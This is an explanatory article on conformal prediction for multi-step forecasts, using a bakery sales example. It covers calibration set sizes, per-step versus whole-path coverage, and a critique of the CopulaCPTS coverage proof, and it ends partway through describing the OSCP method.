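# Judging uncertainty regions for multi-step forecasts: coverage and size in conformal prediction

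## What a forecast region promises and how conformal prediction builds one

A multi-step forecast predicts several future values of a quantity. For example, a bakery chain that orders flour every Sunday might use a model to predict how many loaves each shop will sell on each of the next seven days. The number of future steps is the horizon, written k, so here k = 7. Hardly any of the seven predictions for a shop will be exactly right. A prediction region is a set of values around the forecast that will probably contain the outcome. When the target is one number, such as Monday's sales, the region is usually a prediction interval, say from 167 to 253 loaves.

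Conformal prediction is a family of methods that build such regions from a forecaster's own past errors. The methods don't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape, or that the forecaster is accurate. They do assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, which often doesn't hold for time series.

A forecaster first picks a miscoverage level, α, which is the share of misses they will accept. Some papers call α the significance level. With α = 0.1, the region may miss one time in ten and is called a 90% region. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their regions. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) defines three more terms. A region is valid if it contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. It is calibrated if that probability equals 1 − α, which in practice means close to it on either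 side. The most efficient valid region is the one with the smallest width, area or volume.

For a seven-day forecast, we must also choose whether the 90% coverage should hold for each day separately or for the whole week at once. A forecast for Monday alone is enough to show how the method works.

### Why neither coverage nor size is enough

The whole number line, used as a region for Monday's sales, has 100% coverage and is valid at every α, but the baker learns nothing from it. The bare forecast of 210 loaves is a region of width zero, and no region can be smaller. For a quantity that varies continuously, a region like this also has zero coverage, because the chance that the outcome lands exactly on a point forecast is zero, as Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*.

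Requiring coverage to equal the stated level exactly doesn't fix the first criterion. Suppose a forecaster rolls a ten-sided die for each shop, announcing the whole number line on nine of the faces and the empty set on the tenth. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the regions contain no information about bread. Sound methods sometimes produce milder versions of this. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes a problem with only two possible answers, where a valid 95% region can contain both, and is then certainly right, or neither, and is then certainly wrong.

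Comparing the sizes of regions is therefore useful only when the regions have the coverage they should. Shafer and Vovk also put coverage before size when they build regions. They first secure validity under a weak assumption, then look for efficiency under stronger ones, following advice they trace to the statistician John Tukey.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their co-workers published early forms of the theory in 1998 and 1999, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set it out in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The original version, now known as full (or transductive) conformal prediction, requires a lot of computation. To decide whether a candidate value belongs in the region, it adds that value to the data and retrains the model, and it repeats this for every candidate and every new case. In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou and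 colleagues, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, proposed training the model once and using separate data to measure its errors. Most users now run this version, called split (or inductive) conformal prediction. The review by Stocker and colleagues swaps the labels "inductive" and "transductive".

In the bakery chain it goes like this.

1. Train the forecaster on some of the shops, and keep other shops out of the training altogether. The shops kept out form the calibration set. Suppose there are n = 19 of them.
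2. Run the forecaster on each calibration shop and compare its forecast for Monday with what the shop really sold. The absolute error is the nonconformity score. Any other number that grows as the forecast gets worse would also do.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean "round up". Call it q.
4. For a new shop, put into the region every value whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, this is the forecast plus or minus q.

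Suppose the 19 errors, in loaves, are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 24, 27, 31, 36, 43 and 70. For α = 0.1 the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, 43. For a new shop with a forecast of 210, the interval is 167 to 253. Its width would be the same if the largest error were 700 instead of 70.

The calibration shops have to be new to the forecaster because a model fits its own training data too well. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals built from the training errors can fall far short of their stated coverage. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describes a subtler problem. Someone builds an interval from each of two already trained forecasters and keeps the one whose forecaster had the smaller error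 on the calibration set. Each interval was valid by itself, but the guarantee no longer holds for the selected interval, because choosing a forecaster by its calibration error is a form of training on the calibration set.

Conformal prediction is called "post-hoc" because all of this happens after the forecaster is trained. It needs no access to the forecaster's internals, so the forecaster may be a neural network, a vendor's product or a rule of thumb in a spreadsheet, as long as it can produce forecasts for past cases that it did not learn from. A bad forecaster's large errors make q large and the interval wide, but the interval is still valid.

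The choice of score affects size in the same way. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that if the scores are random noise, the regions keep their coverage but are useless. Using the absolute error as the score gives every shop an interval of the same width, whether it is in a quiet village or a railway station. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried dividing each error by a prediction of how large it would be, which makes intervals narrow where forecasting is easy and wide where it is hard. On simulated data about bank queues, this cut the median width of their 99% intervals from 0.51 to 0.40, for a quantity that ranged from 0 to 0.7. They report no coverage figures for that data set, so readers have to trust that the theorem held there and the narrower intervals kept their coverage.

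### The rank argument

The proof that split conformal regions are valid starts with 20 errors, one for each of the 19 calibration shops and one, still unknown, for the new shop. It assumes that the 20 shops are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution (the probabilities of all their values taken together). Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because a name can't be drawn twice.

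None of the 20 shops was in the forecaster's training data, and the forecaster treats them all alike, so their errors are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new shop's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest). The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than q, the 18th smallest of the old errors. This means that at most 17 old errors are smaller than the new one, so the new error ranks 18th or lower among all 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

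With n scores and the rank r = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the same steps give a coverage of r/(n+1). This is never less than 1 − α because r rounds up, and ties can only raise it. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n+1). Lei and colleagues proved this upper limit and credit the lower one to Vovk. The argument uses only the rank of one error among n + 1, not the forecaster's accuracy or the distribution of the errors.

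The "+1" is easy to leave out. With 10 scores, the ordinary 90% quantile is the 9th smallest, which gives coverage of 9/11, about 82%. The rule picks the 10th, which gives 10/11, about 91%. Sun and Yu print the ordinary quantile in their summary of the standard method, although the formulas for their own algorithm do divide by the number of scores plus one. Software can contain the same error, which lowers coverage noticeably when the calibration set is small.

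### The smallest calibration set that works

With 9 scores and α = 0.1, the rank is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the largest error. With 8 scores, the rank is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. Lei and colleagues then set q to infinity, and the region is the whole number line. No method that uses only the ranks of the eight errors can give a finite region with 90% coverage, because even an interval as wide as the largest error has a coverage of only 8/9, or 89%.

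A finite interval needs the rank to be at most n. Since n is a whole number, rounding up makes no difference to the condition, and it becomes (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n. Multiplying out gives n + 1 − α(n+1) ≤ n, hence α(n+1) ≥ 1, hence

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A 90% interval takes at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Just above the minimum the numbers behave a little oddly:

| Scores n | Rank for α = 0.1 | Error that sets the width | Coverage without ties |
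|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | none, the region is infinite | 100% |
| 9 | 9 | the largest | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | the largest | 90.9% |
| 18 | 18 | the largest | 94.7% |
| 19 | 18 | the second largest | 90% |
| 99 | 90 | the tenth largest | 90% |

Going from eighteen scores to nineteen can shrink the region more than one extra case would suggest, because the method can then ignore the worst error. In the bakery example, this reduces the half-width from 70 to 43.

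Papadopoulos and colleagues used 99 calibration cases in their main experiment, the fewest that allow a finite 99% interval. They predicted Boston house prices, which ranged from 5 to 50 thousand dollars, with three versions of a regression model that differed in the kernel, the function that compares one house with another. They split the data 100 times and tested on 25 houses each time. At the 99% level, the version with the RBF kernel covered 99.6% of the prices, the highest of the three, but its median interval was 29.4 thousand dollars wide, about two thirds of the price range. The version with the ANOVA kernel covered 98.8%, with a median width of 15.4 thousand. Judging by coverage alone would favor the RBF version, even though its median interval was nearly twice as wide and its coverage was less than one percentage point higher.

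The experiment matches the theorem less closely than the paper suggests. At the 90% level the three versions covered between 93.6% and 97.7%. Papadopoulos and colleagues take results above the target as a sign of reliability, but with 99 scores the rank argument gives coverage of exactly 90%. If the splits were random, an excess of several points over 2,500 test predictions is hard to attribute to chance. The ANOVA version even covered more at the 90% level (97.7%) than at the 95% level (97.2%). That can't happen on identical splits, since the 95% interval always contains the 90% one, so probably the splits differed or a figure is wrong. None of this affects the proof, but it does show that coverage well above the target is worth questioning, much as coverage below it is.

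### What the 90% is an average over

The probability in the theorem is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Most misreadings of conformal intervals come from forgetting one of these draws.

Once the chain has drawn its 19 calibration shops, q is fixed, and so is the share of all future shops that the intervals will cover. The chain doesn't know that share, and it need not be 90%. If the 19 shops happened to be easy to forecast, q will be too small for later shops. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of this share for independent draws without ties. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean 1 − α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points with 9 scores, 6.5 with 19, 3 with 99, and a little under 1 with 999. The true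 coverage falls below 80% about 13 times in 100 with 9 scores and about 8 times in 100 with 19.

The theorem holds with 9 calibration cases, but that is rather few for the baker, because coverage can vary widely from one calibration set to another. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that this spread depends only on α and the size of the calibration set. A user can therefore work out, before collecting any data, how many cases will keep the coverage within a chosen tolerance. A few hundred is more sensible than 9.

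The second average is over new cases. If village and city shops are equally common, coverage of 99% in the village shops and 81% in the city shops averages 90%, which is consistent with the theorem. Coverage within a kind of case, or within a period, is called conditional coverage. Lei and colleagues stress that it is a much stronger property, and that without further assumptions about the data and the model, no method can guarantee it for every possible case with intervals of finite length.

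Shafer and Vovk insist that the 90% belongs to the procedure before anyone has seen the data, not to a particular interval once it has been computed. The interval from 167 to 253 comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the outcome nine times in ten. Someone who has looked at the calibration errors, or knows that there is a street festival that Monday, may reasonably refuse to bet on this interval at nine-to-one odds.

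### Why one series in time order is different

The rank argument assumes that the new case is drawn at random from the same population as the old ones. Different shops can come close to meeting this assumption, but successive days at a single shop do not, because their order carries information that shuffling would destroy. Saturdays follow Fridays, and a cold week follows a cool one more often than it follows a hot one.

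In an artificial case, the forecaster's errors grow a little every day, as they might if new residents kept moving into the shop's neighbourhood and nobody retrained the model. Today's error is then always larger than every earlier one, so its rank is n + 1 and the interval misses every day, whatever the size of the calibration set.

Stocker and colleagues give more realistic examples and separate two problems, dependence and distribution shift. Temperatures are dependent because hot days cluster. If the calibration data come from a long mild spell, their errors are small and so is q, but the error of a forecast made just after a heat spike comes from a different population. The size of daily stock returns is dependent in a similar way, since volatile days also cluster. For distribution shift, suppose a model of website traffic is calibrated on data from January to November, and a viral video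 triples the number of visitors on December 1. From then on, the forecasts are far too low and the intervals far too narrow.

Distribution shift is a much worse problem than dependence over time. Stocker and colleagues show that if a process is stationary, meaning its probabilities stay the same over time, and its dependence on the past fades quickly enough, split conformal prediction still has coverage of at least 1 − α minus a small shortfall. Their result offers little protection once the distribution shifts, and the distribution of demand for bread shifts with holidays, price rises and new competitors.

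Sometimes we can avoid the problem by shuffling whole series instead of single time steps. Sun and Yu work with data sets of many separate series, such as the paths of many vehicles or brain recordings from many patients. The steps within each series depend on one another, but the series are independent, so a whole series can play the role that a single shop's Monday played above. The bakery chain could do the same with complete weeks from different shops, provided that no shared event, such as a heatwave, affects them all. A single shop with one long sales record can't use this approach because it has only one series.

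## Deciding what must be covered: each step or the whole path

Suppose the bakery chain puts a 90% interval around each of its seven daily forecasts. A shop manager who reads "90%" may expect the outcomes to fall inside all seven intervals in nine weeks out of ten, but this usually happens far less often. Before choosing a method, the chain has to decide whether the 90% applies to each day or to the whole week, because the widths of the intervals depend on it.

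### Three targets

Write y₁ to yₖ for the outcomes at the k steps of the horizon, and C₁ to Cₖ for their intervals. Per-step coverage applies the stated level to each step separately:

P(yₕ in Cₕ) ≥ 1 − α, for every step h from 1 to k.

Average coverage over all the steps is a weaker requirement than this, because high coverage at early steps can offset low coverage at later ones. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, tested several methods on 96-step weather forecasts. One method, CF-SST, covered 90.7% of outcomes overall but only 86.3% at its worst step.

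Whole-path coverage, also called joint or simultaneous coverage, applies the level to the complete sequence:

P(y₁ in C₁ and y₂ in C₂ and … and yₖ in Cₖ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here one bad Wednesday makes the whole week a miss. Statisticians call the probability of at least one miss the familywise error rate.

This is a strict standard for a long horizon. If a bank forecasts monthly inflation for two years and gets 23 months right, the path still counts as a failure. Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, therefore proposed a target that tolerates a few misses:

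P(K or more of the k outcomes fall outside their intervals) ≤ α.

This is the K-familywise error rate, where K is unrelated to the horizon k. K = 1 gives whole-path coverage again, and K = 3 tolerates two misses. Wolf and Wunderli leave the choice of K to the forecast user. Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012), in *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*, instead count the misses they tolerate, so their k = 2 is Wolf and Wunderli's K = 3.

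*JANET* (English, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2024) builds the tolerant target into a conformal method. It divides each error by the typical error at its step, then scores each past path by its K-th largest scaled error. With K = 3, the two worst steps of a path don't affect its score.

### From one step to the whole path

If the misses at different steps are independent, the probability that all k intervals contain their outcomes is (1 − α)ᵏ. For seven daily 90% intervals this is 0.9⁷, or 48%. For 25 steps it is 0.9²⁵, or 7%.

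When each step's interval has 90% coverage and the errors are perfectly correlated across steps, each path falls inside every interval or outside every interval, so 90% of paths stay inside throughout. If instead every ten-step path falls outside exactly one interval, and this happens equally often at each step, coverage is still 90% at every step, but no path stays inside throughout. Wolf and Wunderli give the general limits for k steps with coverage 1 − α each, where whole-path coverage lies between 1 − kα (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − α.

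| How the misses fall | Paths fully covered, 7 steps | Paths fully covered, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As seldom together as possible | 30% | 0% |
| Independently | 48% | 7% |
| Always together | 90% | 90% |

A seven-day path has 0.7 misses on average in all three rows, so someone who checks each day's coverage separately can't tell which row applies. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Foundation Model Forecasts*. Even if we know the distribution at each step exactly, at least two joint distributions match those distributions and give different probabilities for events that depend on several steps. This matters because two thirds of the pretrained forecasting models they surveyed output only single values or separate distributions for each step.

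Real forecasts mostly fall between the second and third rows. If Monday's sales beat the forecast, Tuesday's probably will too, because the warm weather or new office block that raised them is still there.

Similar arithmetic gives a limit for the tolerant target. The average number of misses per path is kα, and each path with K or more misses accounts for at least K of them, so

P(K or more misses) ≤ kα/K.

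For the bakery's week with K = 2, this is 0.7/2, or 35%. With independent misses the true figure is 15%.

The tolerant target can be easy to meet over short horizons. English and colleagues forecast daily COVID-19 cases in UK regions ten days ahead, at a 90% level. With K = 3, up to two of the ten days may miss. Ordinary per-step 90% intervals with independent misses would already meet that target, since 93% of paths would have two misses or fewer. At this horizon, then, K = 3 is hardly a compromise between per-step and whole-path coverage. Over 24 months it is, because only 56% of paths would have two misses or fewer with the same intervals.

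In that COVID-19 experiment, raising K from 1 to 3 cut the average width from 682 to 468 cases with one forecaster and from 538 to 361 with another, while coverage stayed between 87.5% and 91.25%. The regions shrank because the larger K loosened the definition of a covered path, so the reduction of about a third in width does not show that the method became more efficient.

Setting different miss rates for different steps raises the same problem. In one experiment, *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) raises the accepted miss rate in equal steps from 10% for the first hour ahead to 30% for the fifth. The later intervals are much narrower than with 10% throughout, which may suit a user who cares mostly about the next hour. But the average miss rate doubles to 20%, and if misses are independent, the share of five-hour paths fully covered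 falls from 59% to 32%.

### Many series or one

The available guarantee depends on the data. With many independent series, such as the paths of separate vehicles, the rank argument still holds with one score per series, so coverage is at least 1 − α with a finite calibration set. For per-step coverage, the user applies the argument separately at each step. For whole-path coverage, the user first reduces each past path to one joint score, such as its largest error. In both cases, a hundred vehicles observed for fifty steps provide only a hundred calibration cases.

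The assumption that series are independent is sometimes false. For example, the COVID-19 data come from 380 regions of one country, and infections cross their borders. English and colleagues acknowledge this and expect only approximate coverage on these data. Their 90% whole-path regions contained 88.75% and 87.5% of the test paths with the two forecasters.

The rank argument fails for one long series, such as a single shop's sales record. Cutting the record into weeks doesn't fix this, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. Two weaker kinds of guarantee are still possible.

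One is a long-run average. For each step h, the share of misses over T successive forecasts approaches α as T grows:

(number of misses at step h) / T → α.

Adaptive conformal inference and its relatives achieve this by widening the intervals after a miss and narrowing them after a hit. They don't need the distribution to stay the same. The weakness is in the words "as T grows". Huang and Qiu prove that for their method the gap between actual and stated coverage at step h is at most

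2 × [(M + γ)/(Tγ) + (h + 1)/T],

where M is an upper limit on the size of the errors and γ sets how fast the intervals adjust. They use γ = 0.002. If M is 1, the limit is roughly 1,000/T, which is no information at all after a thousand forecasts and about five percentage points after twenty thousand. Twenty thousand daily forecasts take 55 years. This is a worst case, and on their twelve data sets actual coverage was between 87.3% and 89.8% for a target of 90%.

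Huang and Qiu point out that a long-run average can also hide useless intervals. The ten-sided die from the previous section would satisfy it.

The other kind of guarantee is approximate and needs assumptions about the series. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) assume the series is stationary and its dependence on the past fades fast enough. They show that the coverage error of a whole-path region is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of calibration scores, n, grows. The second is √(D/n), where D is the number of earlier and later time steps that one score draws on, including nearly twice the horizon.

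If the baker has three years of daily sales from one shop, trains the forecaster on the latest 60 days, measures typical errors over a 28-day window and forecasts seven days ahead, then D = 100, n = 995 and the second term is 0.32. Because the constant is unknown, the baker can conclude from the theorem that coverage improves with more data, but can't tell whether three years are enough.

English and colleagues prove a comparable theorem for a single series. They cut the calibration stretch into blocks, rotate the order of the blocks, and treat each rotation as if it were another series. Coverage approaches the stated level as the data grow, if the series is well behaved and the forecaster's errors are small. They tested this on US economic growth, with 100 overlapping windows and an 80% target for the next four quarters. Their regions contained 79% of the paths, while regions from the cruder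 Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally among the steps, contained 83%. This experiment can't show that the two methods differ in coverage, because chance would often move such figures by four points even with 100 independent windows, and the overlap makes them less certain.

*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using 96-step paths from four pretrained forecasters and averaging over six data sets. Whole-path bands with a constant scale contained 88.3% to 89.5% of the paths. Bands scaled using the forecaster's own candidate forecasts contained 90.0% to 90.2%, but were 17% to 21% wider. The paper ranks the two methods by how close their coverage is to 90% and reports width without using it in the ranking, so the wider bands rank first for all four forecasters. For one forecaster, they raised coverage by only half a percentage point.

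### The planner and the resident

He and Yang hold that validity in multi-step forecasting must apply to the whole future path, because decisions may depend on how several future values behave together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the examples of a dam manager scheduling a week of releases, who needs a band that contains the true values on all seven days, and an engineer planning server maintenance, who needs one that does so throughout the next 24 hours.

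Huang and Qiu prefer separate intervals. In their example of a temperature forecast for many regions, residents want upper and lower limits for their own region, and a joint ellipsoid, a rounded set in the space of all the regions' temperatures, may mean little to them. Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025) make a similar case for epidemic forecasts in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*. They argue that users need coverage at each horizon and that whole-path regions are wider than necessary.

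Part of the objection about the resident concerns the shape of the uncertainty region, which is easy to change. A box-shaped region has a lower and an upper limit for each location or step, so users can see at once when an outcome falls outside. English and colleagues chose boxes for this reason. Boxes built directly are also tighter than boxes drawn around an ellipsoid. For two independent, normally distributed quantities with standard deviation 1, Wolf and Wunderli calculate that, at the 95% level, a box drawn around the circular region extends 2.45 on either side of the centre, compared with 2.24 for a box built directly.

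Covering the whole path usually takes wider intervals than covering each step, and a better-shaped region doesn't remove the extra width. For independent, normally distributed errors at the 90% level, the difference grows with the horizon, from about 48% over seven steps to about 74% over 25. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is no extra width. A resident planning a Saturday picnic needs only Saturday's interval, and a whole-week guarantee would widen it to cover six days that don't matter to them. But if the same resident has tomato plants outdoors, they need to know whether the temperature will stay above freezing all week, because a single cold night is enough to kill the plants. The right target depends on whether one miss spoils the decision, so the same person may need both.

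Some decisions need neither coverage at each step nor coverage of the whole path. Jordà and colleagues describe a central bank that sets interest rates from eight quarters of inflation forecasts and cares more about the general course of prices than about an occasional swing. They also defend the common practice of publishing per-period intervals, arguing that it controls the expected share of periods in which the outcome falls outside its interval.

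The baker's flour order depends on the week's total. Adding up the seven lower limits and the seven upper limits gives an interval for that total that is about 2.6 times too wide (7 divided by √7) if the days' errors are independent, similar in size and follow a bell curve. Because the total is a single number, it is simpler to forecast each calibration shop's weekly total, score the error of that forecast, and apply split conformal prediction as for Monday's sales.

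| Question | What to cover | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How warm will it be in this town tomorrow? | That step alone | One long series | Long-run average |
| How many servers does each of the next hours need? | Each step | One long series | Long-run average |
| Will the river stay within its band all week? | The whole path | One long series | Approximate, if the series is stationary |
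| Where will this vehicle be over the next 25 steps? | The whole path | Many independent series | At least 1 − α with finite data |
| Where is inflation heading over 24 months, give or take two odd ones? | The path with K = 3 | One long series | Approximate, if the series is stationary |
| How much flour will a shop use this week? | The weekly total | Many shops | At least 1 − α with finite data, if the shops are exchangeable |

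## Building regions for a whole path from many past series

Suppose the bakery chain wants 90% whole-path coverage for its seven daily forecasts and has complete weeks of data from many shops that it did not use to train the forecaster. It can build an interval for each day at a level above 90%, or give each week a single score.

To compare the methods on a small example, we use a two-step forecast whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The errors are perfectly correlated, so the second is always three times the first. The target is 90% coverage for both steps together, and the calibration set is large enough that its sampling error is negligible.

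### Dividing the misses among the steps

*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) treats each step separately. The method is called CF-RNN because it forecasts with a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one value at a time, but the intervals work with any forecaster.

1. Run the forecaster on n calibration series and record the absolute error at each of the k steps.
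2. At each step h, sort the n errors and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α/k)⌉-th smallest. Call it qₕ.
3. For a new series, the interval at step h is the forecast plus or minus qₕ.

By the rank argument, the interval at each step misses with probability at most α/k. The rest of the proof is Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

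P(a miss at any step) ≤ α/k + … + α/k = α.

This is the Bonferroni correction, and the inequality holds however the errors at different steps are related. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues link the correction to their network predicting all the steps at once, which they argue makes the predictions conditionally independent. Their proof doesn't need conditional independence. Sun and Yu make the common mistake of writing that the correction assumes independent steps. It doesn't, though it is only slightly conservative when the steps are independent.

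With k = 25 independent steps and α = 0.1, each interval covers 1 − α/k = 99.6% of outcomes, so the intervals together contain about 0.996²⁵ ≈ 90.5% of paths. A longer horizon hardly changes this, because (1 − α/k)ᵏ approaches e^(−α), which is about the same value. If the errors at the 25 steps are perfectly correlated, the same intervals contain 99.6% of paths. For normally distributed errors, each interval then extends 2.88 standard deviations on each side when 1.645 would be enough for 90% coverage, so it is 75% wider than necessary.

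In the two-step example, each step gets a 95% interval, with half-widths of 1.96 and 3 × 1.96 = 5.88. Because the errors fall outside their intervals together or not at all, the region contains 95% of the paths.

The correction also needs a lot of calibration series. A finite 1 − α interval takes n ≥ 1/α − 1 scores, and here each step has α/k in place of α, so

n ≥ k/α − 1.

At 90% coverage, a finite Bonferroni region requires at least 69 shops for the bakery's seven days, 249 series for 25 steps and 499 for 50 steps. The 19 shops that were enough for Monday's interval are also enough for a two-day region, but not a three-day one. Sun and Yu had 100 calibration series for their 50-step COVID-19 forecasts, about a fifth of the number required. With only the minimum number of series, the largest error at each step sets the width there, so a single strange series can widen the region at every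 step where its error was the largest.

### One score for the whole path

Ranking whole paths avoids both problems. Each series has errors e₁ to eₖ, and its score is the largest of them. The score is at most q exactly when every error is at most q, so if q bounds the score 90% of the time, the region covers the whole path 90% of the time, and the allowed 10% miss rate does not have to be divided among the steps. Nine calibration series are enough for a finite 90% region, whatever the horizon.

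The largest raw error is a poor score, though, because errors usually grow with the horizon. The last step then determines the score, and the first step gets an interval just as wide. In the example, the second error is always larger, and its 90% quantile is 3 × 1.645 = 4.93. Both intervals therefore have a half-width of 4.93, which is right for the second step but three times too wide for the first.

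The remedy is to put the errors on a common scale before taking the maximum:

score = max(w₁e₁, …, wₖeₖ).

This score is at most C exactly when each error eₕ is at most C/wₕ. With weights of 1 and 1/3, the two scaled errors in the example are equal, the score's 90% quantile is 1.645, and the half-widths are 1.645 and 4.93. The scaled and unscaled regions both contain exactly 90% of the paths, so we can't distinguish them by coverage.

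Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the weights by optimization. They forecast, for example, a pedestrian's path, where the error at each step is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, so each region is a circle. They split the calibration series into a fitting set and a certifying set.

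1. On the fitting set, find the weights that make the 1 − α quantile of the scores as small as possible. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1.
2. Fix the weights and compute the score of every series in the certifying set.
3. Take the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of those m scores. Call it C.
4. For a new series, the radius at step h is C/wₕ.

If the weights did not have to add up to 1, the best solution would be to set them all to zero, which would make every score zero and every radius meaningless.

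The optimization looks awkward because it contains a maximum inside a quantile. Cleaveland and colleagues replace the maximum with constraints that each score be at least as large as each of its weighted errors. Because minimizing favors small scores, these constraints give the same optimal value as an exact maximum. They then write the quantile as the solution of a linear program and add that program's optimality conditions as constraints. Some of these conditions require the product of two variables to be zero, which makes the full problem a linear complementarity program.

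What the program minimizes isn't the width of the region. If rₕ = C/wₕ is the radius at step h, then 1/rₕ = wₕ/C, and adding up over the steps gives

1/r₁ + … + 1/rₖ = 1/C.

Making C small therefore means making the sum of the inverse radii large, or equivalently making the harmonic mean of the radii small. Small radii dominate a harmonic mean, so the program will widen the interval at a difficult step by a lot to make the one at an easy step slightly narrower. This makes no difference in the perfectly correlated example, where the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the half-widths are again 1.645 and 4.93. If the two errors are independent, the optimal half-widths are about 1.69 and 7.67. They add up to 9.4, against 7.8 for the Bonferroni correction, although both regions contain about 90% of the paths.

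### A threshold for each step

Sun and Yu's method, CopulaCPTS, estimates a copula, which describes how several quantities depend on one another once each has been replaced by its own percentile. The chance that Monday's and Tuesday's errors are both below their 90th percentiles is 90% if the two errors are always at the same percentile, and 81% if they are independent. Boole's inequality gives the lowest chance that any form of dependence allows, and the Bonferroni correction guards against that worst case. Estimating the real copula should therefore allow lower thresholds than the Bonferroni correction does.

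CopulaCPTS splits the calibration series into two halves.

1. The first half gives the distribution of the errors at each step, so that any error can be converted into a percentile.
2. For each series in the second half, convert its k errors into k percentiles.
3. For any set of thresholds u₁ to uₖ, count the second-half series that are below the threshold at every step, and divide by the size of the half plus one. This is the empirical copula.
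4. Search for the thresholds with the smallest sum for which that share is at least 1 − α.
5. Convert each threshold back into an error, using the distributions from the first half. These errors are the radii.

In the example, both thresholds are 0.9, and the half-widths are 1.645 and 4.93. With independent errors, both thresholds are the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, and the half-widths are 1.95 and 5.85. The search minimizes the sum of percentiles rather than the sum of widths, so moving a threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the sum, even if the interval becomes much wider.

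### Fitting and certifying on the same series

Sun and Yu state as a theorem that CopulaCPTS covers the whole path with probability at least 1 − α for any finite calibration set. They add that any thresholds satisfying the condition in step 4 give this coverage. The proof in their appendix doesn't establish the theorem, and a simple counterexample shows that it is false.

Suppose the first half is large enough to give the percentiles almost exactly, the second half has nine series, α is 0.1 and the errors at two steps are independent. The share in step 3 is a count divided by ten and has to reach 0.9, so all nine series must be below both thresholds. The search lowers each threshold until it is just above the largest of the nine errors at that step. At each step, a new series stays below the threshold with probability 9/10, because its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten.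 Since the steps are independent, the region contains 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of new paths. With seven independent steps it contains 48%, the same as the chain's uncorrected daily 90% intervals.

Adding a few more series doesn't help much. With 19 in the second half, the thresholds must be above 18 of them, and the search leaves out the series whose removal lowers the thresholds most. Coverage in the two-step case is then about 83%.

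The faulty step in the proof generalizes from one dimension. In ordinary split conformal prediction, if a new error is larger than q, the quantile is q whether we enter the error in the list at its true value or as infinity. We can therefore treat the new case as one of n + 1 exchangeable cases before we see it. Sun and Yu make the same claim for lists of k percentiles, and they justify it for a new series that is above the thresholds at every step. But a series misses the region if it is above the threshold at just one step. If the search had included such a series, it might have raised that threshold a little to cover the series and lowered another to compensate. So the thresholds depend on whether the new series took part in the search, and the nine series that did take part have an advantage over it.

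The next step in the proof is that the rank of the new series is uniformly distributed, but lists of percentiles can't be ranked in general. If one shop's forecast was worse on Monday and another's was worse on Tuesday, neither shop ranks above the other.

The shortfall shrinks as the second half grows, because the share of series inside a box then approaches the true probability for every possible box at once. Sun and Yu had more than a thousand simulated series in each half, and their coverage was close to 90%. The risk of a shortfall is greatest when the horizon is long and there are few series.

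An easy repair, which Sun and Yu include as a variant in their appendix, is to use the same percentile threshold at every step. The score of a series is then its highest percentile, and the second half is needed only to find the quantile of these scores, so the ordinary rank argument applies. Sun and Yu found no significant difference in coverage or area between this variant and the full search, so the full search appears to gain little while giving up the guarantee.

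### Radii from one half, a correction from the other

In *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, Pang and Margellos (2025) propose Optimal Selection Conformal Prediction (OSCP), which also uses two halves but does all the fitting on the first.

1. On the first half, with n₁ series, find the radii r₁ to rₖ with the smallest sum such that at least ⌈(n₁+1)(1−α)⌉ series lie within them at every step.
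2. For each series in the second half, compute the score max(e₁ − r₁, …, eₖ − rₖ). It is positive if the series leaves the region anywhere, and negative if it stays inside with room to spare.
3. Take the usual conformal quantile of the second-half scores. Call it R.
4. For a new series, the radius at step h is rₕ + R.

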